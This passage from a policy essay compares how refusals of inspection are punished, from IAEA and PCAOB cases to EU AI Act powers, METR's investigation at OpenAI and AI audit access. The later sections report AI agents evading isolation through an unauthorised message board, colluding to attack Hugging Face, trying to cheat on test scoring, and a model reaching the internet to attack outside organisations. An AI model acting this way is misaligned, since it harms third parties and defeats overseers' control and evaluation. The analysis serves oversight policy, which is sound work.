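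Force has so far failed to restore access, though. It helped turn a partial refusal into a nearly complete one, and it weakened later threats. The threat of bombing can persuade a government to admit inspectors only if it believes that doing so will prevent the bombing. By the time of the September referral, Iran had suffered two wars and was under UN sanctions and an American naval blockade. The Board could add little to that pressure, and it could not promise an end to the attacks.

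The Islamabad memorandum gave Iran a better reason to cooperate by linking supervision of the uranium to an end to the war. It collapsed too soon to show whether Iran would have complied.

The IAEA has since asked for less. Its November 2026 report encouraged "incremental steps" towards normal inspections, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran could begin with a small research reactor that escaped the 2025 strikes. An attacker would learn very little from a visit there, and it would test whether Iran is really keeping inspectors out because of the danger.

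## Automatic loss of market access: auditors, medicines and chip exports

By the time the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the Security Council, other governments had little left to threaten it with. The United States has more leverage over companies, because it decides who may sell shares on its exchanges, sell medicines to its patients or buy its advanced technology. Three American rules withdraw that access when inspectors can't get in, and two of them apply even if the refusal comes from the company's own government.

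| Rule | Whose refusal counts | Time limit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit inspections | A foreign government's | Two years in a row (three until December 2022) | A ban on trading the shares of companies that use the auditor |
| Medicines | The factory owner's, operator's or agent's | None | The law treats the factory's drugs as adulterated |
| Export checks | The buyer's government's | 60 days, then 60 more | Extra paperwork for sellers, then possibly a licence requirement |

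### China's auditors and the countdown to delisting

After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies on American exchanges. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers to see whether the auditor gathered enough evidence to approve the accounts. Foreign auditors have to accept these inspections too.

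China did not permit them routinely, according to Winston & Strawn's *SEC Approves PCAOB Framework for Determinations Under Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. It argued that working papers could contain state secrets. Meanwhile, Chinese companies went on raising money in New York. In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain on the Nasdaq exchange, disclosed that its staff had invented roughly $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which works like this:

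1. At least once a year, the PCAOB considers whether a foreign authority is preventing it from fully inspecting or investigating the auditors in some jurisdiction, as PCAOB's *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains.
2. If so, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, identifies the companies that used those auditors. Gensler (2021), in *Statement on the PCAOB's Actions*, committed the SEC to doing this every year.
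3. If the SEC identifies the same company for enough years in a row, it must ban trading in that company's shares.

Only the first step leaves much room for judgement. The PCAOB doesn't have to show that a company's accounts are false or that the company obstructed anyone. Once it finds that it lacks full access, the countdown runs until a finding of full access resets it to zero.

On 16 December 2021, the PCAOB found that Chinese authorities were preventing it from fully inspecting auditors in mainland China and Hong Kong (PCAOB, 2021). With a three-year countdown, the trading bans would have begun in 2024.

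China changed course well before then. In April 2022 it proposed dropping a rule requiring Chinese regulators to lead any such inspection. On 12 August five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. They cited the cost of staying and the small volume of trading there, but their departure also put some of the most sensitive audit files out of the inspectors' reach. On 26 August the PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement on access.

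The PCAOB set three criteria to judge whether the agreement gave it complete access, according to *PCAOB announces unprecedented access to firms in China and Hong Kong* (Sherry, 2022). First, it needed sole discretion over which firms, audits and possible violations to examine. Second, its staff had to be able to see complete working papers and keep the information they needed. Third, they had to be able to interview anyone involved in the audits.

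Inspectors tested this in Hong Kong from September to November 2022 and concluded that the Chinese authorities "did not obstruct" them, National Law Review reported. On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its finding. Later that month Congress cut the countdown from three years to two. China had already granted access by then, so the shorter deadline can't have produced it, but the Senate had passed a similar bill in 2021 and China knew that it might become law.

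### What the audit inspectors found

The first inspections covered eight audits by KPMG's mainland Chinese firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm, according to Caproasia's *United States Accounting Board Secures Full Access to Inspect China Firms* (2022). The PCAOB reported in May 2023 that in all four of the KPMG audits and three of the four PwC audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

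The inspection findings don't mean the accounts were wrong. The PCAOB often finds many faults when it first inspects firms in a country, and it picks riskier audits to inspect. But investors had relied on these firms for years without any outside check on their work.

The access also covered investigations. In November 2023 the PCAOB fined three China-based firms and four people a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. Most of that came from two PwC firms whose staff had shared answers to internal training tests.

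The PCAOB had no finding of obstruction in effect against any country at the end of 2025. In October 2026 its chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, observed inspections in Shanghai and met China's chief securities regulator, according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026). American officials were scrutinising the 2022 agreement more closely at the time. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reported that the American side would not lower its standards for inspections in China and that cooperation still depended on full access. China has allowed inspections for four years, and the PCAOB can restart the countdown if China stops allowing them.

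### Medicines from a factory that obstructs inspectors

American law has long prohibited drug factories from refusing inspection. According to WLF (2015), a legal foundation in Washington, Congress in 2012 added the adulteration rule mentioned earlier, which applies if the factory's owner, operator or agent "delays, denies, or limits an inspection" or refuses entry. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

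The FDA considers a factory to be delaying an inspection if, without a reasonable explanation, it won't agree to a start date, asks to postpone an agreed one, or keeps an investigator out of a working area until a later day. Handing over records late can also count as delay.

Limitation means letting the investigator in but not allowing a full inspection. A factory might halt production so that there is nothing to watch, refuse to let the investigator take samples, or black out parts of a record that the FDA is entitled to read. However, it is usually allowed to withhold prices and financial data, which the law excludes from the inspection, and it can object to photography if it can document that taking pictures would harm the product. These exceptions protect some of the same interests as managed access.

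The Japanese ingredient maker Nippon Fine Chemical lost access to the American market under this rule. During an inspection, its employees stood shoulder to shoulder to keep an FDA investigator away from laboratory equipment, and the company refused to provide copies of some records. The FDA put it on an import alert, which lets border officials detain a company's drugs without examining them, and sent it a warning letter in 2016.

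The FDA could stop the drugs at an American port without help from the Japanese police, because American law lets officials turn away imports that merely appear adulterated.

The medicines rule covers obstruction by the people who run a factory but doesn't mention obstruction by their government. American food law bars food from a foreign plant if either the plant or its government refuses to admit American inspectors. A plant counts as refusing if it doesn't let them in within 24 hours of a request, unless the two sides agreed on another time.

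Medicines are harder to ban than most foods because patients may have no substitute. The FDA has exempted some drugs in short supply from import bans it imposed over poor manufacturing. A factory that is the only source of an essential medicine may reasonably expect a similar exemption if it obstructs an inspector.

### Sixty days, then sixty more

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of advanced technology. Its officials carry out end-use checks, visiting a foreign buyer before or after a sale to confirm that it is a genuine business and that the goods are where they should be. For AI chips, these checks are the closest existing equivalent to a compute audit, although officials on a short visit can more easily confirm that the chips are in the building than find out what they are computing.

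In China, the bureau relies on the Ministry of Commerce to arrange these visits. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China* mentions reports that the Chinese government had persistently refused to schedule the visits promptly.

On 7 October 2022, the day it announced sweeping controls on chip exports to China, the bureau also set deadlines for the checks. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes two steps:

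1. If officials can't complete a check within 60 days of asking for it, the bureau starts the process of adding the buyer to its Unverified List. Sellers can then no longer use exceptions to the licence rules. For goods that need no licence, they must obtain a signed statement in which the buyer promises, among other things, to cooperate with checks.
2. If the buyer's government is still preventing the check 60 days after the listing, the bureau starts the process of adding the buyer to the Entity List. Sellers then need a licence for the goods named in the listing, which may be everything that American export rules cover, and officials often refuse to grant one.

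A company with no restrictions could therefore face addition to the Entity List after about four months. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second period began immediately and ended on 6 December.

The deadlines required officials to consider a penalty but did not require them to impose one. Winston & Strawn's *BIS Imposes New Controls Targeting China's Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Industries* calls the policy "automatic consideration". The bureau controls the Unverified List on its own, but a committee of several government departments decides by majority vote whether to put a company on the Entity List. Removing a company from the Entity List requires a unanimous vote, so a single department can keep it there.

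### YMTC and the other companies on the list

The bureau added 31 Chinese companies and institutions to the Unverified List that day. The best known was Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), China's largest maker of flash memory chips. According to the law firm WSGR, two senators had spent years trying to get YMTC onto the Entity List.

Nazak Nikakhtar, a former head of the bureau, expected many of the companies to end up on the Entity List. In Export Compliance Daily's *New UVL Policies Could Lead to More Entity Listings*, she said China's commerce ministry had sometimes given officials only half a day for a check, and she doubted they could rule out doctored records.

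The first results were better than she predicted. In early December, Alan Estevez, who then ran the bureau, reported a "change in attitude" at the Chinese ministry (Export Compliance Daily, *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes*, 2022). On 16 December, the bureau took 26 Chinese parties off the Unverified List because it had verified that they were legitimate (Federal Register, *Revisions to the Unverified List and the Entity List*, 2022).

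Some of them had been on the list only since October, such as Beijing Naura Magnetoelectric, part of a group that makes chip equipment. Others had been on it longer, including two subsidiaries of the drug manufacturer WuXi Biologics, which the bureau listed in February 2022. The parent company's shares fell by more than a fifth the next day, even though this was the milder list. According to WuXi Biologics (2022), both subsidiaries came off the list after American officials visited them in coordination with the Chinese ministry.

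The government moved YMTC to the Entity List on the same day because officials thought it might pass American goods to Huawei and Hikvision, two Chinese companies already on the list, according to Federal Register (2022). The move was not a response to a blocked check.

One of the day's two rules included Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment, which makes chipmaking machines, among the 26 parties that the bureau had verified, while the other put it on the Entity List for acquiring or trying to acquire American goods in support of China's military modernisation. An end-use check can establish that a buyer is real and has the goods, but the American government may still not want the buyer to have them.

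The nine companies that were added to the Entity List over blocked checks were all in Russia. "When a host government persists in preventing a check, there are real consequences," said Matthew Axelrod, the official in charge of enforcement, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List* (2022). But the United States had already cut off most technology exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine that February, so the listing added few restrictions and Russia would have gained little by arranging the checks.

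In August 2023 the bureau removed another 27 Chinese parties from the Unverified List, days before the American commerce secretary visited Beijing. The timing suggests that diplomacy can affect when a company gets off the list, though the checks may have justified every removal.

### Does the export policy still apply?

As of 14 August 2026, the regulation still let the bureau put a buyer on the Unverified List if the buyer's government prevented a check (eCFR's *Restrictions on exports, reexports and transfers (in-country)*). The bureau added 18 more parties in April 2025, including five in China and six in Finland (Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2025)).

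It is less clear whether officials still keep to the 60-day deadlines. These come from a memorandum, which the bureau can ignore or replace without changing the regulations. The bureau doesn't appear to have withdrawn it publicly, but outsiders generally don't know when officials requested a particular check, so they can't tell whether a listing came on time. The audit law's countdown is more secure because it is set by statute and the PCAOB publishes its findings.

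In November 2026 the bureau made whole countries responsible in a looser way. Its new rule restricts exports of advanced AI chips to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The bureau also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026). It says only that it will "consider" these penalties, so governments can't know how much evasion would trigger one, or when.

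### Why China let the inspectors in

PCAOB (2022) credited the Act for its access to Chinese auditors. *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022) complained that access had taken "more than 15 years and an act of Congress". The PCAOB had an interest in crediting the Act, but the timing supports its claim. China gave way within two years of the Act, before the SEC had banned trading in any company under it.

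The export checks show a similar pattern, since the Chinese ministry became more helpful in the 60 days after the memorandum. China's strict pandemic rules may explain some of the earlier delays, but most of those rules were still in force when the checks increased that autumn.

In both cases China wanted something that the United States could withhold without anyone else's permission. Compliance Week's *PCAOB announces 'complete access' to audit papers of Chinese firms* reported that hundreds of Chinese companies faced possible delisting. Unlike UN sanctions on Syria or Iran, a trading ban was not subject to a Russian veto. The American government could also carry out the threat at home, through the SEC or customs officers, even if no inspector entered China.

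The deadlines helped by making delay work against China. A government that postpones an ordinary inspection gains time, and the inspectors have to persuade somebody to punish it. Under the Act, each year without access brought the trading ban closer, and China could stop that only by letting the inspectors in. The fixed date also gave Chinese companies and their investors a reason to press the Chinese government before the ban took effect.

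UN sanctions on Iran also returned automatically after a fixed period, but Iran still kept inspectors out of the bombed sites. Part of the difference is that China could see how cooperating would lift the penalties. One successful round of inspections would end the threat of delisting, and a completed check could get a company off the Unverified List within weeks. Iran had no comparable assurance that its sanctions would end.

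That assurance is fragile. If the United States keeps putting companies on the Entity List for other reasons soon after they pass a check, China may decide that arranging checks isn't worth the trouble. Saddam Hussein's government came to a similar conclusion about sanctions in the 1990s.

The inspectors also asked for access that China could accept. The PCAOB wanted to read accountants' files, and some of the most sensitive ones were no longer at issue after five large state-owned companies withdrew from US exchanges. A market penalty might not have persuaded China to open a weapons laboratory.

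### Companies that pay for their government's refusal

Many of the Chinese companies that missed end-use checks blamed their government's policies, according to WSGR. As Akin Gump points out, the bureau concedes in its own rule that a company may be added to the Entity List through circumstances "outside of its own control". A company willing to be inspected can't make the Ministry of Commerce schedule the visit.

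The audit law would harm a wider group. A trading ban would hurt a Chinese company that had kept honest accounts, and it would also hurt the American shareholders whom the law is supposed to protect. They would have to sell before the ban or hold shares they could no longer trade at home.

The best defence of these rules is that they don't depend on anyone's guilt. If officials can't find out where a shipment of chips has gone, the risk that somebody has diverted it is the same whether the company or the ministry blocked the visit. Restricting further sales is then a precaution that doesn't require an adverse inference from the refusal. As with the presumption against imports from Xinjiang, exempting every blameless company would let a government protect a guilty one by forbidding the visit.

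This defence is stronger for a temporary restriction than for a near-total ban that only a unanimous committee can lift. It is also stronger if the company has another way to clear itself. The Unverified List formally provides one, since the bureau may accept an "alternative bona fides verification process" when a government won't cooperate (eCFR). The regulation doesn't say what that involves, but shipping records or a visit to the same company's site in another country might be enough.

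In September 2025 the bureau extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it did not extend Unverified List restrictions in the same way. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025) explains that a subsidiary may never have received the goods that officials failed to check.

### Retaliation and the search for other markets

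In October 2025, a month after the United States issued the ownership rule, China announced much tighter controls on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets, motors and electronics. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, both governments suspended their measures for a year. The American suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, according to PolicyRisk's *BIS Shuffles 'Unverified' Naughty List*.

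*China places 10 US entities on export control list, restricts dual-use exports* (Hsiao, 2026) describes China's decision in June 2026 to ban exports of goods with military uses to ten American companies and organisations. Neither that ban nor the earlier dispute was about inspections, but they show what China could do if the United States penalised a large group of its companies over blocked checks. Making a consequence automatic makes the threat more believable, but it also makes it harder for officials to hold back when carrying it out would be expensive. The bureau made only the decision to consider a listing automatic, which left it some freedom but weakened the threat.

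The threat is also weaker when the refuser can manage without the market. Alibaba, JD.com and other large Chinese companies are now listed in Hong Kong as well as New York, so a delisting would hurt them less than it would have in 2020. In 2025 Chinese regulators told technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, partly to help domestic chipmakers. Cutting off those chips would therefore be a weak penalty.

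Using the penalty can speed this up. YMTC responded to its listing by turning to Chinese suppliers of chipmaking equipment. Once a company has replaced its American suppliers, the bureau has fewer new sales to block and fewer shipments to check.

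## Model audits: what happens when an AI developer refuses

The European Union can also punish refusal by restricting access to its market. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and puts extra duties on developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of serious, large-scale harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to enforce these duties through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. In most other places, outside evaluators examine AI models at the developer's invitation.

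### The Commission's powers, in order

The four provisions that matter most here are *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*, as published by the European Commission. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the first three as a sequence of escalating powers. The fourth sets the fines.

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer for technical documents and any other information needed to check compliance. The Commission must set a deadline in the request and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026 under the title "Simple request for information". In EU competition law, a company can leave a "simple" request unanswered without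 risking a fine, but Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for failing to comply with a request.

Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own tests on the model when the information it has gathered isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a warning from the Commission's panel of scientific experts. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and its request for access must state a deadline and the fines for missing it.

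Under Article 93, the Commission can, "where necessary and appropriate", ask a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a risk that an evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to give access. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's annual worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that turnover is below €500 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

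### What counts as access

A developer could appear to comply with Article 92 by giving evaluators a slow, heavily filtered version of its model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) is meant to prevent this. It took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

The Commission can ask for the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training that largely determine how it behaves. It can also ask to inspect and change the state of the system while evaluators are using it. The access may match what the developer's own employees have, or go further. Developers must not impose technical or other constraints that "materially impede an appropriate evaluation". The Commission can also specify how fast the model must respond.

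The European Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, but only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A developer with those logs could read the test questions and train its next model to pass them. Switching the logs off makes it harder for the developer to notice if an evaluator copies something secret.

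Each access decision must set a time limit. Before the limit expires, a developer can ask for more time, but it has to give reasons. The Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm the investigation.

Developers can't choose their inspectors, as Syria tried to do by refusing a visa. A developer may argue that an expert isn't independent or can't protect its secrets, but the Commission decides. To judge independence, it has to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. This could be a problem for the few organisations that have tested the most advanced models, because many of them did so by working with developers.

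The AI Act does not let the Commission search the offices of a general-purpose model's developer, although the Commission can search a company's offices in a competition case. If a developer refuses access to a model stored on servers in California, European officials can't take it themselves and can only punish the refusal.

### Daily fines and market bans

The AI Act seems to anticipate daily fines like the one All-Feed faced for obstructing American safety inspectors. Article 101 mentions a "periodic penalty payment" in its rules on how the Commission should set the amount of a penalty, and the implementing regulation mentions such payments in its rules on how long the Commission has to act.

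However, neither text says that the Commission may impose periodic payments or sets a rate for them. EU competition law does both, allowing up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover for each day of delay. A developer could easily challenge a daily penalty based on a passing phrase, so it is safer to assume that the Commission cannot impose one. The Commission can consider the length of a refusal when it sets an ordinary fine, and it could presumably make a new request and fine the developer again for refusing that.

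It is less clear whether refusal alone can lead to a market ban. Article 93 doesn't list refusal as a reason for withdrawing a model, but its "necessary and appropriate" test is broad. The Act separately requires developers to cooperate with the Commission, so a refusal is itself a breach. The Commission could argue that a model nobody can examine should not be on sale. The developer would reply that a ban is disproportionate unless someone has shown that the model is dangerous. No court has yet ruled on these arguments.

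The Commission can act faster through interim measures, which may include keeping a model off the market before formal proceedings begin. To use them, it needs an apparent breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. Refusing access could satisfy the first condition but not, by itself, the second. The Commission would need evidence of danger from another source, such as an incident report or a warning from an employee.

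Refusal could even protect a developer from one of the milder measures. The Commission can demand that a developer reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but this condition can't be met if the developer prevents the evaluation. American medicines law avoids this problem by penalising the obstruction itself.

### The first requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations.

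Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but it judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as cited in Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026). On 9 October the European Commission convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on models escaping control. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that the AI Office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

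According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission later asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which might open that month or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). Both companies had replied, so neither had openly refused. If the Commission finds the replies incomplete, it can fine the companies or ask for access to their models under Article 92.

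In an open letter, the campaign groups The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain urged EU leaders to support every step from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. According to Uuk, they also argued that the EU needs the capacity to check developers' own declarations, because the strictest duties depend on them.

### Does the law cover models still in testing?

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Constantin reported that some lawyers say this puts both incidents outside the Commission's powers, because they happened during tests. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

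The wording of the Act gives the Commission some support, because it requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess dangers that may come from developing a model as well as from selling it. That argument is stronger for a model already on the market than for one that a company has used only internally. In the Hugging Face attack, an internal OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attributes roughly 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved.

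The dispute affects access as well as fines. If the exemption covers unreleased models, a developer can lawfully refuse the Commission access to the models that caused these incidents, because the Commission would have no right of access to them. A developer could also raise the argument in good faith and gain time while the courts consider it. UPS gained time similarly by disputing inspectors' authority over its delivery trucks.

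### What METR could see at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders examine the Hugging Face attack, but on terms it had agreed with them. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI models can do and how they might become dangerous. Two of its staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI between late July and mid-August 2026. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

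METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. It also found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how OpenAI's test was scored so that they could cheat.

The table sets out the access that the investigators had.

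| Subject | What OpenAI allowed | What remained closed or out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| The main model | Records of its actions and written reasoning | Running the model |
| Data | About 1,300 agent transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Unauthorised message boards during training since May, and attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July |
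| Questions | Seven agreed questions, mainly about the agents' behaviour | OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes |
| Publication | The general scope and terms of the visit | Any other non-public information that OpenAI chose to redact |

OpenAI gave METR more access as the work went on. It first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. METR pointed out gaps in the data in its draft reports, and OpenAI invited the team back twice. By the last visit, OpenAI had added 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. From this it estimated that its transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages.

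OpenAI also removed some technical obstacles. It turned off its safety filters for METR's team because they had interfered with the analysis. It raised the limit on how much text the team could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens (short pieces of text) a minute.

The team needed that capacity because three people couldn't read over a thousand very long transcripts in six days. They delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. METR acknowledged that these agents made mistakes and that it probably hadn't caught them all. With more time or a larger team, the investigators could have relied less on the agents.

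The most serious gap was the lack of access to the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution with a model that had helped attack another company, but it meant that nobody outside OpenAI could test how the model would behave in slightly different circumstances. If the EU's rules apply to unreleased models, the Commission could ask for access in a case like this, because its access can go beyond what employees have.

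None of these limits was strictly a refusal, because METR had no right to anything beyond what OpenAI had agreed to. METR wants a stronger position in future. According to The Decoder, it has documented 44 incidents of agents misbehaving at major developers, and it thinks independent researchers should lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Those researchers would be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data.

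### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company accused them of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

The researchers denied wrongdoing in an open letter a week later. Korbak said that he had heard he was fired for how he communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR" had been his job. The letter said that Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping it possible to monitor AI systems, and had removed sensitive details before sharing material. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*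 (2026).

OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement, Forlini reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). It said an investigation had found that the three employees broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details in the public statement.

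Both accounts could be partly true. A company can authorise an employee to talk to an evaluator and still object to what he passes on. Outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI's objection was reasonable without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies said.

METR's team had spoken in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who have seen colleagues lose their jobs over contact with outsiders may say less in the next evaluation. The three researchers said that former colleagues were already afraid to speak. The published terms of METR's agreement with OpenAI mention no ban on reprisals like the one in the UN's torture-prevention protocol, though the agreement may have contained one.

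### Why an invited evaluator has little leverage

If a developer refuses an invited evaluator's request, the evaluator can negotiate, leave, or say publicly what it was unable to see. It can't obtain a warrant, impose a fine, or pass the case to a body that must act on it. The developer can end the visit, restrict publication, or invite a different evaluator next time.

METR said that it depends on good relationships with companies and that its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. It acknowledged that these concerns influenced some of its drafting, editing and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. The ICRC faces a similar problem in prisons.

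Publication still gives an evaluator some influence if the developer wants a credible report. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny in August and would have gained little from a report in which METR said it had seen only a fraction of the evidence. That is probably part of why OpenAI provided more transcripts when METR noted the gaps in its drafts, though some OpenAI researchers may just have wanted a better investigation.

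This influence disappears if the developer never invites evaluators. A company that admits them can end up with pages of published criticism, while a rival that keeps them out may get one line in a news story. Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body with no legal power to demand access, faced this problem early on. At a summit in November 2023, leading companies backed government testing of new models, but Politico reported the following April that most of them had not let the institute test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed such testing later that year, by agreement.

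### American rules on refusal

The White House Accord of September 2026 did not solve the problem of refusal, because the companies' promises to work with independent auditors are voluntary. Each company chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor that asks for too much risks losing the client. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that mislead consumers, and might argue that a company misled them by advertising an audit that it then obstructed. Such a suit would punish the false claim but would not give the auditor access.

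California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, and must say in their reports on new models how far outside evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to involve any, so a developer that turned every evaluator away could comply by saying so. Lying about it could bring a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

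SB 53 also protects some employees who report serious dangers to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues with the power to act. It doesn't list private evaluators such as METR, so an employee who tells a visiting evaluator about a danger may have less protection than one who tells the government.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, similarly requires safety plans and quick reports of serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It gives outside auditors no general right to examine a model.

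Three federal proposals would go further, though none had become law by early December 2026, according to the AI policy publication Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much a developer could gain by refusing:

- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. A developer would find it harder to delay an evaluator who is already in the building, although it could still keep documents or models from him.
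- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If officials can withhold approval until they have seen enough, delay works against the developer.
- The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators would have less to measure a company against.

Requiring approval is the strongest of these rules for a company that wants to sell a model. It has less effect on a model the company uses only internally, like the main model in the Hugging Face attack. Placing evaluators inside the company would cover that case better, if their rights extend to unreleased models.

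### How much access does an audit need?

An auditor who asks for everything gives the developer an easy excuse to refuse, so researchers have tried to match access to the question an audit has to answer. In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that "black-box" access, which only lets auditors send inputs to a model and read its outputs, is not enough for a rigorous audit. They wanted auditors to have access to the model's internal workings too, along with documents, code and data from its development.

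These forms of access answer different questions:

| Access | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Using the model, with and without its safety filters | What will it do when somebody tests it? |
| Logs and written reasoning | What did it do in a particular incident? |
| Weights and internal activity | Has it learned something that ordinary tests don't reveal? |
| Training data and code | How did its behaviour arise? |
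| Staff and internal documents | Does the company follow its own safety rules? |

More of one kind of access doesn't make up for a lack of another. METR had excellent records of what OpenAI's internal model had done, but it couldn't run the model to check what else it might do.

In January 2026 AVERI, a non-profit that promotes AI auditing, proposed four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles the best existing practice, in which evaluators get limited access for a short time, and the highest would be strong enough to support an international agreement. With a scale like this, readers could judge how far to rely on an audit, and a developer couldn't present a two-day visit as a full inspection.

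Developers have good reason to guard weights in particular, because anyone who copies them has the product. Managed access can reduce much of this risk. Auditors can work on the developer's own computers, with no means of copying the weights, and take away only results that both sides have checked for secrets. Or the developer's staff can run tests the auditors designed, although the auditors then need a way to confirm that the staff used the right model.

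### Putting a refusal in the audit report

Financial auditors have long had a way to report that a company withheld evidence. If the gap is important but limited, they give a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for the part they couldn't check. If the gap could affect the accounts as a whole, they resign where the law allows it or disclaim an opinion, which means they say they can't give one.

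AI auditors could do the same by listing in their reports each significant request for access, the developer's answer, the reason it gave and the conclusions they could not reach as a result. METR's report already does part of this. It describes what was out of scope and opens by stating that, except where the text says so, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR could publish the general terms of its visit because OpenAI had agreed to that before anyone knew what the investigation would find.

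The contract should therefore protect the list of refusals from redaction. A developer may object that the list would reveal a secret, such as the existence of an unreleased model. The auditors could then describe the item in general terms, for example as "an internal model involved in the incident", and still report that they could not run it.

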